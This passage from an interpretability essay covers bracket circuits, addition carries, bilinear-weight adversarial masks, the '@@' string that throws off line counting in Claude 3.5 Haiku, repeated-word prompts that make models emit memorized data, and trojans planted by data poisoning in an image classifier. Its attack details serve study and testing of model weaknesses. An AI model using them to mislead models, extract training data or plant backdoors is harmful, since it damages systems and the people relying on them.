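The circuit is also a little less complete than its diagram suggests. The diagram shows four connections, but the channels involved have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The researchers left out a set of attention channels in the third layer that do nearly the same averaging as the second layer's, and scaled up the second layer's output to compensate. To test this simplification, they replaced the third layer's contribution with a scaled copy of the second layer's, which raised the model's average loss on Python code (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) by 0.0007. Removing the contribution altogether raised the loss by 0.004, so most of what the third layer adds to this channel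 is a copy of what the second layer adds.

If the description is right, it implies other mistakes too. None of the three steps subtracts brackets that the code has already closed, so a finished list earlier in the file should raise the average just as an unmatched bracket does.

### Why ordinary models fail on long lists too

The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the weakness doesn't come from sparse training. The result might mean that dense models also average brackets, in which case a circuit traced in a sparse model would predict the behavior of untraced models.

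But the dense models could fail through a different mechanism. Keeping track of an opening bracket over a long stretch of code is difficult for any small model, and anyone who tested lists of increasing length would have found the problem without looking inside the model. The researchers' data show that sparse and dense models tend to find the same tokens hard to predict, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random starting points.

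The formula could help distinguish the two explanations. A nested list of 20 tokens has a signal of 0.10 and produces the wrong answer. Putting a four-token comment with two stray opening brackets before the list raises the signal to 4 ÷ 24, or 0.17, which should correct the answer. Four ordinary tokens would lower the signal to 0.08. If dense models fail just because the input is long, adding the stray brackets shouldn't help. If the comment attack worked on dense models, that would also be better evidence of a shared mechanism than the long lists are, because the attack depends on how the model counts.

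The team also looked for more direct evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an existing dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This experiment edited activations instead of the input, and it concerned quotation marks instead of brackets. The team had also trained the sparse model to match the dense one, so the result doesn't show that separately trained models would use the same mechanism.

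### A readable circuit can still be wrong

A 2026 replication of this work, using models trained on simple English stories, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits than dense ones and that these circuits look easy to interpret. But it also found a more basic problem, which is that the program for extracting circuits can produce one that doesn't reflect what the model does.

The model normally reads a clause about a named person and continues with "he" or "she". In one experiment, the replication used the program to search for a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model has no reason to do this, but the program found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95 percent of the time. This circuit was larger than the one for the real task, which had about ten parts, but ideally the search would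 have found nothing.

Other circuits performed a real task, but differently from the full model. In one case, an attention head attended strongly to the person's name in the full model but equally to every token in the extracted circuit. The circuit still worked because it included only the channels of the head that respond to names. Some parts also changed meaning. One was active on men's names in the full model and on women's names in the circuit, with the opposite sign.

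The experiment most relevant to constructed inputs used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences used to extract the circuit, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that matches the first name's gender or the one opposite to the second's. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81 percent of such sentences, compared with 89 percent of the mixed ones, so it must mostly have matched the first name. The replication repeated the extraction from 100 random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target performance. Many of those circuits were almost always wrong when the names had the same gender. Someone who relied on one of them would have predicted that the model fails on sentences it usually gets right.

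The replication set the removed parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits, an important difference from the original, in which Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average activation. According to the replication's conclusion, averages might have given more faithful circuits, and the criticism applies only to the extraction method. Training models to be sparse could still be useful with a better extraction method.

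Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem, writing that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. In this stricter test, researchers replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a random input, and each relevant activation with one from an input on which it should mean the same thing. If the explanation is right, performance shouldn't change. Gao and colleagues defended using averages by arguing that unrealistic activations should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. The nonsense circuit weakens this defense, although the search that found it used zeros rather than averages. Other researchers have suggested removing random or deliberately unfavorable subsets of the parts outside the circuit, because a search that removes them all at once can exploit errors that cancel out.

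The objection is weaker against the bracket circuit than against circuits that researchers have judged only by how well they perform in isolation. The long-list test measured the relevant activation in the unmodified model. An account with the wrong mechanism might have predicted one of the two errors by luck, but probably not both. The tests support the averaging and the threshold, but they don't show whether the circuit includes every part that matters on other code.

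### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit describes one task, and the same weight may do something else in another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tried to describe single weights across all the text on which a model was trained. For each weight, they did the following:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the tokens at which the model's predictions change most.
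2. Give those passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 short computer functions that say where the weight should matter.
3. Restore the weight only where a function is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the function is false, and measure again.
5. Keep the best function and test it on new text.

The measure in the third step is called recovery:

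recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

The fourth step uses the same formula, and its result is called the inverse. The score is the lower of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing a weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the function is true brings the loss down to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down only to 2.008, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. The researchers counted a weight as interpretable if its score was at least 0.75 and the function was true for no more than half of all tokens. In the code model of Gao and colleagues, for example, one weight matters almost exactly when the current token is "import" or "from".

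| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Under the strict test, a weight's average score over ten samples had to pass the threshold and be clearly above the noise. The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones, which match the results of the less strict test on new text. Changing the language model that writes the descriptions shifted the percentages by up to about 30 points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

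Each description predicts when a weight will matter in text that wasn't used to write it, and in sparse models many of these predictions hold. The descriptions don't predict what the model will output, so nobody could derive the bracket attacks from them alone. The functions also use only a few neighboring tokens, while the bracket circuit depends on the entire context. The new text came from the same kind of source as the old, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave open whether the descriptions would hold for text from a different kind of source.

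In dense models, the size of a weight can be misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer by calculating the direct effect of each token or feature on each possible output. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. Such interference weights are a side effect of superposition. Someone who predicted the model's completion from this connection would be wrong, because other connections outweigh it. Removing the 70 percent of these connections that had the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01. The researchers had to run the model on a large amount of text to identify them, because the weights alone weren't enough.

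### Long chains of carries

Arithmetic is a good subject for this kind of test because everyone agrees on the right answer and the steps that lead to it. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. People add from right to left so that they know each carry before they need it. The transformer writes its answer from left to right, so it has to work out whether a carry will arrive from columns it hasn't written yet.

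For most digits of the answer, the researchers concluded that the model looks at three columns. It adds the two digits in the current column, and adds one more if either of these is true:

- The digits in the next column to the right sum to 10 or more.
- The digits in the next column sum to exactly 9, and those in the column after that sum to 10 or more.

This rule gives the right answer to 45 + 55. For the hundreds digit, the tens sum to 9 and the ones to 10, so a carry arrives and the model writes 1. It fails on 445 + 555:

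| Column | Sum of its digits | Carry that should arrive | Carry by the rule | Digit by the rule | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ones | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To find the thousands digit, the rule checks the hundreds and the tens, which both sum to 9, but it never reaches the ones, where the carry starts. It gives 0 instead of 1,000. The prediction specifies which sum will fail, which digit will be wrong and what the wrong answer will be.

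Quirke and Barez found that the model had a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and a high loss on sums like 445 + 555. Sums like 45 + 55 are a good control because they also need a carry to pass through a column that sums to 9, so the two kinds of sum differ mainly in how many such columns the carry must cross. They trained a second model from a different random start and with a different answer format, and it had the same weakness. But a high loss only shows that the model gave the correct digit a low probability, not that it wrote the particular wrong digit that the rule implies.

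The researchers say they predicted this failure by analysis and confirmed it by experiment. However, they present the high loss on long chains in their study of training, before they set out the three-column rule, so it is hard to tell how much of the rule they knew when they made the prediction. They also hadn't worked out exactly how the model calculates the first two digits of the answer, or tested their account of how the final layer combines the three heads' results. A separate breakdown of the final losses, which the researchers call not very informative, doesn't help judge the failure. Sums that involve a 9 have the lowest loss of any kind, below 0.001, probably because the category includes the short chains that the model can handle.

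An ordinary test of 1,000 random five-digit sums could have found the problem. If the three-column rule applied to every digit, it would fail on roughly one sum in 75, or about 13 in the test. *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) reports a related weakness found from behavior alone. On 20-digit sums, which were longer than those in training, almost all of the transformers' mistakes came on sums with at least three carries, two of them in neighboring columns. Knowing the mechanism also explains why the failure happens and where it begins, since the rule implies that a carry can safely pass through one 9 but not through two.

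Transformers can learn to avoid this failure. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a later algorithm that sorts columns into those that definitely produce a carry, those that definitely don't, and those that sum to 9 and might. It combines these results across several columns, so it can follow a carry along a longer chain. A forecast based on the first model's algorithm would be wrong for a model that had learned this one.

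Larger language models may look even less far ahead. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that they use only the next column to guess whether a carry will arrive, and compares this hypothesis with the answers that models give. With two numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain only when its digits sum to 9, which happens one time in ten. With more numbers, larger carries are possible and more sums are ambiguous:

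chance that the carry is uncertain = (m − 1) ÷ 10

Here m is how many numbers are being added, up to ten, and the digits are random. The chance is 20 percent for three numbers and 30 percent for four, so a model that looks one column ahead should make more mistakes as m grows. This hypothesis gives a numerical forecast, but it describes how far ahead models look without tracing the components they use to do so. It also dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 add.

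### Pictures calculated from weights

The bracket and addition researchers had to run their models on examples to find out how the models worked. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) instead calculated images that mislead a network from its weights, without running it on any image. They could do this because they chose a type of layer that is easy to analyze.

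Ordinary layers apply a curved or bent function to each neuron, which makes it difficult to express the output in terms of the input. A bilinear layer takes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them together. For a network with one such layer, the score for a digit is then exactly:

score = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

Here x is the image, and each v is a pattern of pixels called an eigenvector. The dot stands for their overlap, found by multiplying the image and the pattern pixel by pixel and adding the results. Each λ is the strength of a pattern and can be negative. The patterns and strengths come from the weights alone.

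Many of the strongest patterns resemble a digit or one of its strokes. An earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), reported that keeping only ten patterns per digit reduced accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by less than 1 percent.

To make the network mistake other digits for a 3, Pearce and colleagues did the following:

1. Take a set of the strongest patterns, including one that supports "3".
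2. Calculate a faint picture, or mask, that overlaps with that pattern but has zero overlap with the others in the set.
3. Add the mask to images of any digit.

Suppose the pattern has a strength of 2 and an image of a 7 overlaps with it by 0.5. The pattern then adds 2 × 0.5², or 0.5, to the score for "3". If the mask raises the overlap by 1, the contribution becomes 2 × 1.5², or 4.5. But if the image's original overlap is −0.5, the mask changes it to 0.5, and the contribution stays at 0.5. So the formula can also be used to find images on which the mask should fail, at least as far as this pattern is concerned.

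The masks lowered the network's accuracy much more than versions with randomly shuffled pixels did, and they raised the share of images it labeled as the intended digit. Shuffling is a good control because it keeps every pixel's brightness and changes only the arrangement. The masks worked even though the researchers had trained the network on noisy images to make it more robust. The masks don't look like a 3, so a person who had seen only the network's answers would have had little reason to try them.

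The researchers built a second mask from edge pixels that are active in fewer than 1 percent of images. In a network trained without noise, some patterns gave large weights to pixels at the edge, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network had learned quirks of a few training images. This mask also led the network to give the chosen wrong answer. Ordinary test images would rarely reveal the weakness because they almost always leave those pixels blank. In the earlier paper, training with noise removed the large edge weights and raised accuracy from 98.05 to 98.34 percent.

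The same method recovered the hidden rule in a puzzle set by Stephen Casper, in which a network answers "true" if an image resembles either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Others had solved the puzzle using the training images and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found one dominant pattern that computes the required similarity. The network squares an image's overlap with this pattern, so a large negative overlap contributes as much as a large positive one, and both versions of the 1 count.

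The formula holds for every possible image, so it could predict the effect of edge pixels that the training images rarely used. But it becomes unwieldy in deeper networks, because each pattern in one layer depends on many patterns in the layer before, and the number of patterns multiplies. In language models, the researchers started from features that sparse autoencoders had learned from text, so the explanation again depended on data. They found a circuit that reverses the sentiment of the word after "not", and its two strongest patterns had a correlation of 0.66 with the activation of one of its output features. They chose this circuit as a clear example, and all the misleading inputs they built were pictures of digits.

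## Do such predictions work in larger language models?

The bracket, addition and digit networks were small enough to trace almost completely. Commercial language models are much larger, and researchers can describe only parts of what they compute, but they have used these partial explanations to design new inputs. In the most detailed case, they worked out how a model determines where to end a line of text and found two characters that disrupt this process. But when researchers used written descriptions of neurons to make predictions about new sentences, the descriptions were often wrong.

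### Counting characters in a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. A model that predicts such text has to predict where each line ends, although its tokens aren't labeled with their character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

Their main example is a passage with at most 50 characters per line. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes ten characters with the space before it and the period after it. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

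According to Gurnee and colleagues, the model decides in three steps:

1. Count the characters since the last newline, the token that ends a line.
2. Compare the count with the width of earlier lines to estimate how much room is left.
3. Compare the room left with the length of the next word. If the word doesn't fit, predict a newline.

Attention heads in the first two layers do most of the character counting. Each head attends to the last newline for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over the most recent ones. Tokens average about four characters, so a head can convert a number of tokens into a rough number of characters. As an invented example, suppose a head attends only to the newline for the first 8 tokens of a line and has shifted all its attention away from it by token 16. Its output would represent about 8 × 4 = 32 characters early in the line and 16 × 4 =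 64 characters later, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. One head therefore gives only a crude estimate. The combined output of five heads in the first layer explains 93 percent of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97 percent.

The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of activation space. Line width lies on a similar curve. For the second step, "boundary heads" rotate one curve relative to the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One head might match a count of 42 with a width of 50, for example, and so attend strongly to the previous newline when about eight characters are left. A single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so the model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of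 their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. After finding one such head, the researchers correctly predicted that others must exist.

In the third step, the model represents the room left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. A boundary calculated from only three dimensions ranked a place that needed a newline above one that didn't 91 percent of the time.

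Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by editing activations. When they replaced the model's count with the average activation for a different count, the model changed its decision about whether to output a newline. Ablating the dimensions that hold the count substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. These edits show that the model uses the count, but not what text would make it miscount.

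### Two characters that upset the count

To find such text, the researchers looked at what the counting heads do outside wrapped prose. In git diffs, which list the changes between two versions of some code, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attended instead to the string "@@". A line in a git diff can start with a pair of "@@" marks around some line numbers, followed by code. It can make sense there to start counting after the marks instead of at the newline.

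The researchers reasoned that "@@" might also disturb the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. They inserted it into the aluminum passage without changing the length of the line, so the right answer stayed the same. The insertion disrupted the model's prediction of the newline, which had originally had a probability of 0.79. As the explanation implied, the heads attended to "@@" as well as to the previous newline.

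Any odd string in the middle of a sentence might confuse a model, so the team also inserted 180 different two-character strings in the same place. Half of them repeated one character, as "@@" does. Most of the 180 strings had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the model's top prediction. Strings that repeated a character were no more disruptive than the others. Seven strings, including "@@", were much more disruptive, and most of these come from code or serve as separators, such as ">>", "}}" and "||".

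The researchers chose "@@" based on how the heads behaved, before trying it in prose, but they found the other six strings by trying pairs. About 4 percent of the 180 strings were highly disruptive, so a string chosen at random was unlikely to do as well. But testing all 180 on one passage takes very little time, and someone who knew nothing about the heads could have found several disruptive strings that way, though not the reason they work.

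The pairs also provide evidence about that reason, because strings that drew more of the counting heads' attention tended to change the probability of a newline more. This is only a correlation. To test whether the heads cause the error, a researcher could leave "@@" in the passage, force the heads to attend to the newline as they did without it, and check whether the model goes back to predicting a newline.

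The prediction specified a string and the heads it would distract, but not how far the probability would fall. In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter and inserted "@@" into one of them. If the part after "@@" was longer than the other piece, the model chose the other piece as the shorter one, regardless of the order of the choices. One would expect this if the model measures the text from "@@" onward.

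If so, moving "@@" ten characters to the right should lower the model's count by up to ten, or by less if the heads still attend partly to the newline. That would be a numerical prediction like those for the bracket circuit.

The model had probably seen "@@" many times in code but rarely in prose. The altered passage is unlike the wrapped prose from which the researchers derived their explanation. The prediction succeeded on this passage because they had also looked at how the same heads behave on code. If they had studied only prose, they would have had no reason to choose "@@".

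### Do open models count the same way?

Outside researchers can't inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can look for the same mechanism in models whose weights are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) did this with 1,000 web documents wrapped to 150 characters per line. It measured how often each model predicted a newline in the right place, and how well a linear probe on the model's best layer could read the number of characters since the last newline.

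| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Variation in the count explained by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 87% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 85% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 72% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 36% |

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2, with about 1.5 billion parameters, got 19.7 percent of the newlines right, while Pythia-410m, with roughly a quarter as many parameters, got 63.8 percent. T-Tech suggests that the training data matter more, since some models have seen much more text with fixed line widths.

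The count is about equally readable in the two Pythia models, but the larger one predicts newlines nearly twice as often. The smaller model may not compare the count with the line width, or it may be worse at predicting the next word, whose length it also needs.

In most of the models, the average activations for different counts form a smooth curve, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The count was easiest to read somewhat later than in Haiku, usually between layers 3 and 6. T-Tech describes its probe results as correlational, and it didn't try inserting "@@". The results support the claim that other models represent the count similarly, but they don't show whether the same strings would mislead those models.

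In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested whether the curve also appears when two Gemma models and one Qwen model track other quantities, namely bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. Similar curves appeared where the model could work out the quantity from the current token. Where it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no clear structure. The rotation was also 4 to 10 times stronger in the Qwen model. A prediction of how another model tracks brackets could therefore easily be wrong if it were based on the line-breaking account.

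### Why repeating a word confuses a model

In 2023, Milad Nasr and others reported that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times, it could start producing unrelated text, including passages memorized from its training data. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), Yona, Shumailov and colleagues proposed an explanation that starts with the attention sink. The sink here is the first token of the text, whatever it is, rather than a fixed score as in the bracket circuit, and many heads give it a very large share of their attention.

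They studied LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, and found that it produces the sink in two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token. A little later, a few neurons respond to the mark by making that token's activation vector very large, which attracts attention in later layers.

The first layer in LLaMA-2 has no direct information about which token comes first. Its heads tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself, and its unusual output serves as the mark. The weakness follows from how a head calculates its output:

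output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Each v is a vector that depends on one token, and each a is the attention that token receives. If all the tokens are the same, so are the v's, and because the a's add up to 1, the output is v. A single token also gives the output v, so the layer's output doesn't distinguish a long run of one word from the start of a text.

A real prompt has other words before the repetition, but their influence shrinks. If the head attends equally to k earlier words and n repetitions, the earlier words receive this share of its attention:

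share = k ÷ (k + n)

With ten earlier words, the share is 50 percent after ten repetitions and 1 percent after 990. Yona and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for a whole transformer. They also measured the effect in LLaMA-2, where the first layer's output for a repeated word became almost the same as its output for the word alone. The neurons that enlarge the first token's vector then also enlarged the repeated tokens' vectors, and ablating those neurons shrank the vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens.

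This explanation of a known failure also implies that the failure doesn't require exact repetition. In LLaMA-2, different heads in the first layer detect the first token for different groups of words. If a text contains only words from one group, that group's head should misidentify later words as the first, even though no word is repeated. Yona and colleagues constructed such sequences and reported two short examples in which the second token's vector was nearly as long as the first's. In one, the lengths were 18.4 and 16.5, while ordinary tokens after the first have far shorter vectors.

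Someone who had only watched the model repeat words would probably not have made this prediction about new inputs. Yona and colleagues confirmed the effect on the model's activations, but they didn't measure how often the new sequences make it produce unrelated or memorized text, because it is difficult to tell whether a given output came from the training data. A fuller test would measure this and use sequences of the same length that mix words from different groups as the control.

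The explanation is also incomplete. Some words don't produce a sink in LLaMA-2 however often they are repeated, so something else must affect the outcome. It also isn't known how a false sink leads a model to output its training data. The large vectors and the neurons that cause them also appeared in LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and Mistral, but the first layer's way of detecting the first token was specific to LLaMA-2, so the prediction about groups of words may not hold in other models.

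The researchers used the explanation to design a repair. They held one of the neurons at its normal value for every token after the first, and in their examples the model went back to repeating the word. The edit changed three models' scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points. The repair acts on the neuron that both repeated words and the new sequences activate, whereas a filter for repeated words would miss the new sequences.

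### Prompts that excite a chosen neuron

Gurnee, Yona and their colleagues started from a mechanism and built an input by hand. In feature synthesis, a program searches for the input instead. This is harder with text than with images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a small amount. An unrestricted search over text also tends to produce gibberish.

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, addressed both problems. Their program replaces one token at a time and keeps the prompts with the best score:

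score = activation − λ × average surprise

A token's surprise is high when a language model gives it a low probability given the preceding words. The number λ sets how much weight the search gives to fluency. The program searches with eight values of λ at once, producing prompts that range from fairly natural ones with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations.

The researchers applied the method to Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. One neuron in layer 10 responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and "so if". They used the method to find other prompts that activate it, including the Spanish "ejemplo", misspellings such as "exmaple", and odd combinations such as "i.e. for example". They compared the prompts it found with the passages that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. When the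 two were about equally fluent, the method's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher. The highest activation found was about 10.

The misspellings show that the neuron doesn't depend on one exact token. The combinations suggest that it adds up evidence from several phrases, and if so, we could predict its response to a new combination. But the published prompts don't test this cleanly, because the words around the phrases also vary. One prompt with "so for example" gave an activation of 7.34, and one with "ie example, if" gave 6.71. A better test would use the same sentence with each phrase separately, and then with both together.

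The prompts that activate a neuron most strongly can also be misleading about what it usually does. Many unrelated prompts activated the "example" neuron up to about 5, and it responded mainly to examples only above that level. A neuron in layer 3 was harder to interpret even at its highest activations, which came from numbered lists, the word "depending", and words like "module" and "subsystem". The search can also miss important prompts. In 60 runs from different random starting points, the highest activation found for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

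The method's main advantage is in finding unusual text. When Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that matched random directions in activation space, their program did much better than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, but the scan did slightly better when they allowed only fairly fluent prompts. So optimized prompts are a good way to discover that a neuron responds to something nobody expected, but they don't show what the model will output. Both attackers and people testing a model's defenses can also use searches guided by its internals to attack its safety training.

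### Testing descriptions of neurons on new sentences

A large model has too many neurons for people to study one at a time. In 2023 Steven Bills and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, such as "days of the week". To score each description, they had GPT-4 use it to guess the neuron's activations on ten passages, then measured how well the guesses correlated with the real ones.

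Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated the descriptions as predictions. They took a random sample of 300 from the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the best 0.6 percent of the total. If a description is right, the neuron should be active on every word or phrase that fits it and on nothing else. This can go wrong in two ways, so the researchers needed two sets of sentences:

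1. To find cases where the neuron should be active but isn't, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each one in a sentence.
2. To find cases where the neuron is active but shouldn't be, they searched a large collection of text for whatever activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description.

They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent of them valid. They then calculated two measures:

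precision = fitting phrases that activate the neuron ÷ all fitting phrases

recall = fitting phrases that activate the neuron ÷ all phrases that activate the neuron

The average precision was 0.64, so neurons failed to respond to about 36 percent of the phrases that fit their descriptions. The average recall was 0.50, so about half of the phrases that did activate a neuron didn't fit its description. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The descriptions were still much better than chance, scoring 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with zero when the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons.

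These were among the highest-scoring descriptions, so the original score must have missed many errors. Huang and colleagues explain why with a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the description "years 2000 and 2001". The original test used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. The mistake shows up only if a random passage contains "2001":

chance of catching the mistake = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

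Here p is the share of passages that contain "2001". If p is one in 1,000, the chance is about 0.5 percent. When researchers build sentences from the description, about half contain "2001", which makes the mistake obvious. Constructed sentences therefore test a description much better than random text does.

The researchers also tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers as their descriptions suggest. For example, they gave the model the sentence "The year after 2023 is" and replaced the activations of neurons described as responding to years or numbers with their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If the neurons carry the year, the model should answer "2001". They used similar tasks for verb tenses and capital cities, and measured how often the answer changed as expected.

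In most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Neurons described as responding to numbers had more effect than random ones, but far less than neurons the researchers chose by measuring which were most active on the relevant words. They could not change the answer as expected in any task by editing a single neuron.

This second result is partly evidence against using single neurons, not just against the descriptions. If a model spreads the concept of a year over hundreds of neurons, even a perfect description of one of them won't help much in predicting the answer. Huang and colleagues also attribute some of the errors to the vagueness of ordinary language. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contained the phrase "related to", and it isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" includes pasta. They suggested writing descriptions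 in a programming language, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later did for the weights of sparse models.

Newer work mostly describes the features of sparse autoencoders, which usually respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, but it is not clear that these descriptions give better predictions than descriptions of neurons. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. They had a language model write new text resembling the passages that activate a feature, and checked whether the feature was active on it. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to respond, although people who compared the texts agreed that the new ones resembled the originals. In all seven types of autoencoder they tested, features became less reliable on average as the autoencoders grew larger. Better wording can't fix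 this problem completely, because a description that fits all the known examples can still fail on new text of the same kind.

T-Tech found another kind of error when it looked up automatic descriptions of the features that track position in a line. Many descriptions sounded plausible but didn't mention position. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble when they read through examples themselves. They saw dozens of features related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after testing them on text they had wrapped at known widths.

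Some developers of automatic feature descriptions now test them with constructed sentences. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has a language model read a description and write varied sentences of 15 to 30 words that should strongly activate the feature. This checks for the first kind of error that Huang and colleagues measured, in which a feature fails to respond to text that fits its description. It can't reveal the second kind, in which a feature responds to text that its description leaves out, because every test sentence is written from the description.

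## Can interpretability tools find faults planted in an image classifier?

A description of a feature is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of what the feature responds to. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault in a network and testing whether an interpretability tool helps other people find it. In 2023 Casper and colleagues planted 12 such faults in an image classifier and tested 25 tools on it. A public competition used the same network the following year. Some tools made certain faults easy to recognize, but in the 2023 study no tool helped people choose the right answer more than half the time overall.

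### A fault with a known answer

The faults are trojans, which make the network give a chosen output when the input contains a chosen trigger. Attackers usually plant them by data poisoning, which means adding the trigger to a small share of the training images and changing the labels of those images to the chosen output. The network then learns this false connection along with the true ones.

An ordinary test set doesn't reveal a trojan if none of its images contain the trigger. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), a clean network trained on ImageNet got 72.4 percent of the test images right, and five networks with trojans got between 71.3 and 71.7 percent. With the trigger in the image, those five gave the planted answer at least 98.7 percent of the time.

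Finding a trojan also means working backward from an existing mistake to the input that causes it. In the baseball and great white shark example, researchers found a feature first and predicted a mistake from it.

### Twelve trojans in one network

Casper and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and trained it for two more passes through the data, which now included poisoned images. They used three kinds of trigger:

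- For patch trojans, they pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one in every 3,000 images. The patch covered about 8 percent of the image. They varied its color and position and blurred its edges, so that the network couldn't simply learn to respond to a sharp border.
- For style trojans, a program redrew one in every 3,000 images with the colors and textures of another picture, such as a jaguar's coat.
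- For natural-object trojans, they added nothing to the images. Another network searched the training photographs for an object, such as a fork, and the researchers changed the label on about one photograph in 1,500.

Half of the patch and style trojans work on any photograph, and the other half only on photographs of one class. For the second kind, the researchers also added the trigger to images of other classes without changing the labels, so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and class. They chose the target classes at random.

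| Trigger | Kind | Photographs affected | Planted answer | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley face | Patch | Any | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any | Ice cream | 100% |
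| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any | Spoonbill (a bird) | 42.8% |

The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by 2.9 percentage points. This is a larger drop than in the other benchmark, but nobody could tell from it what was wrong with the network.

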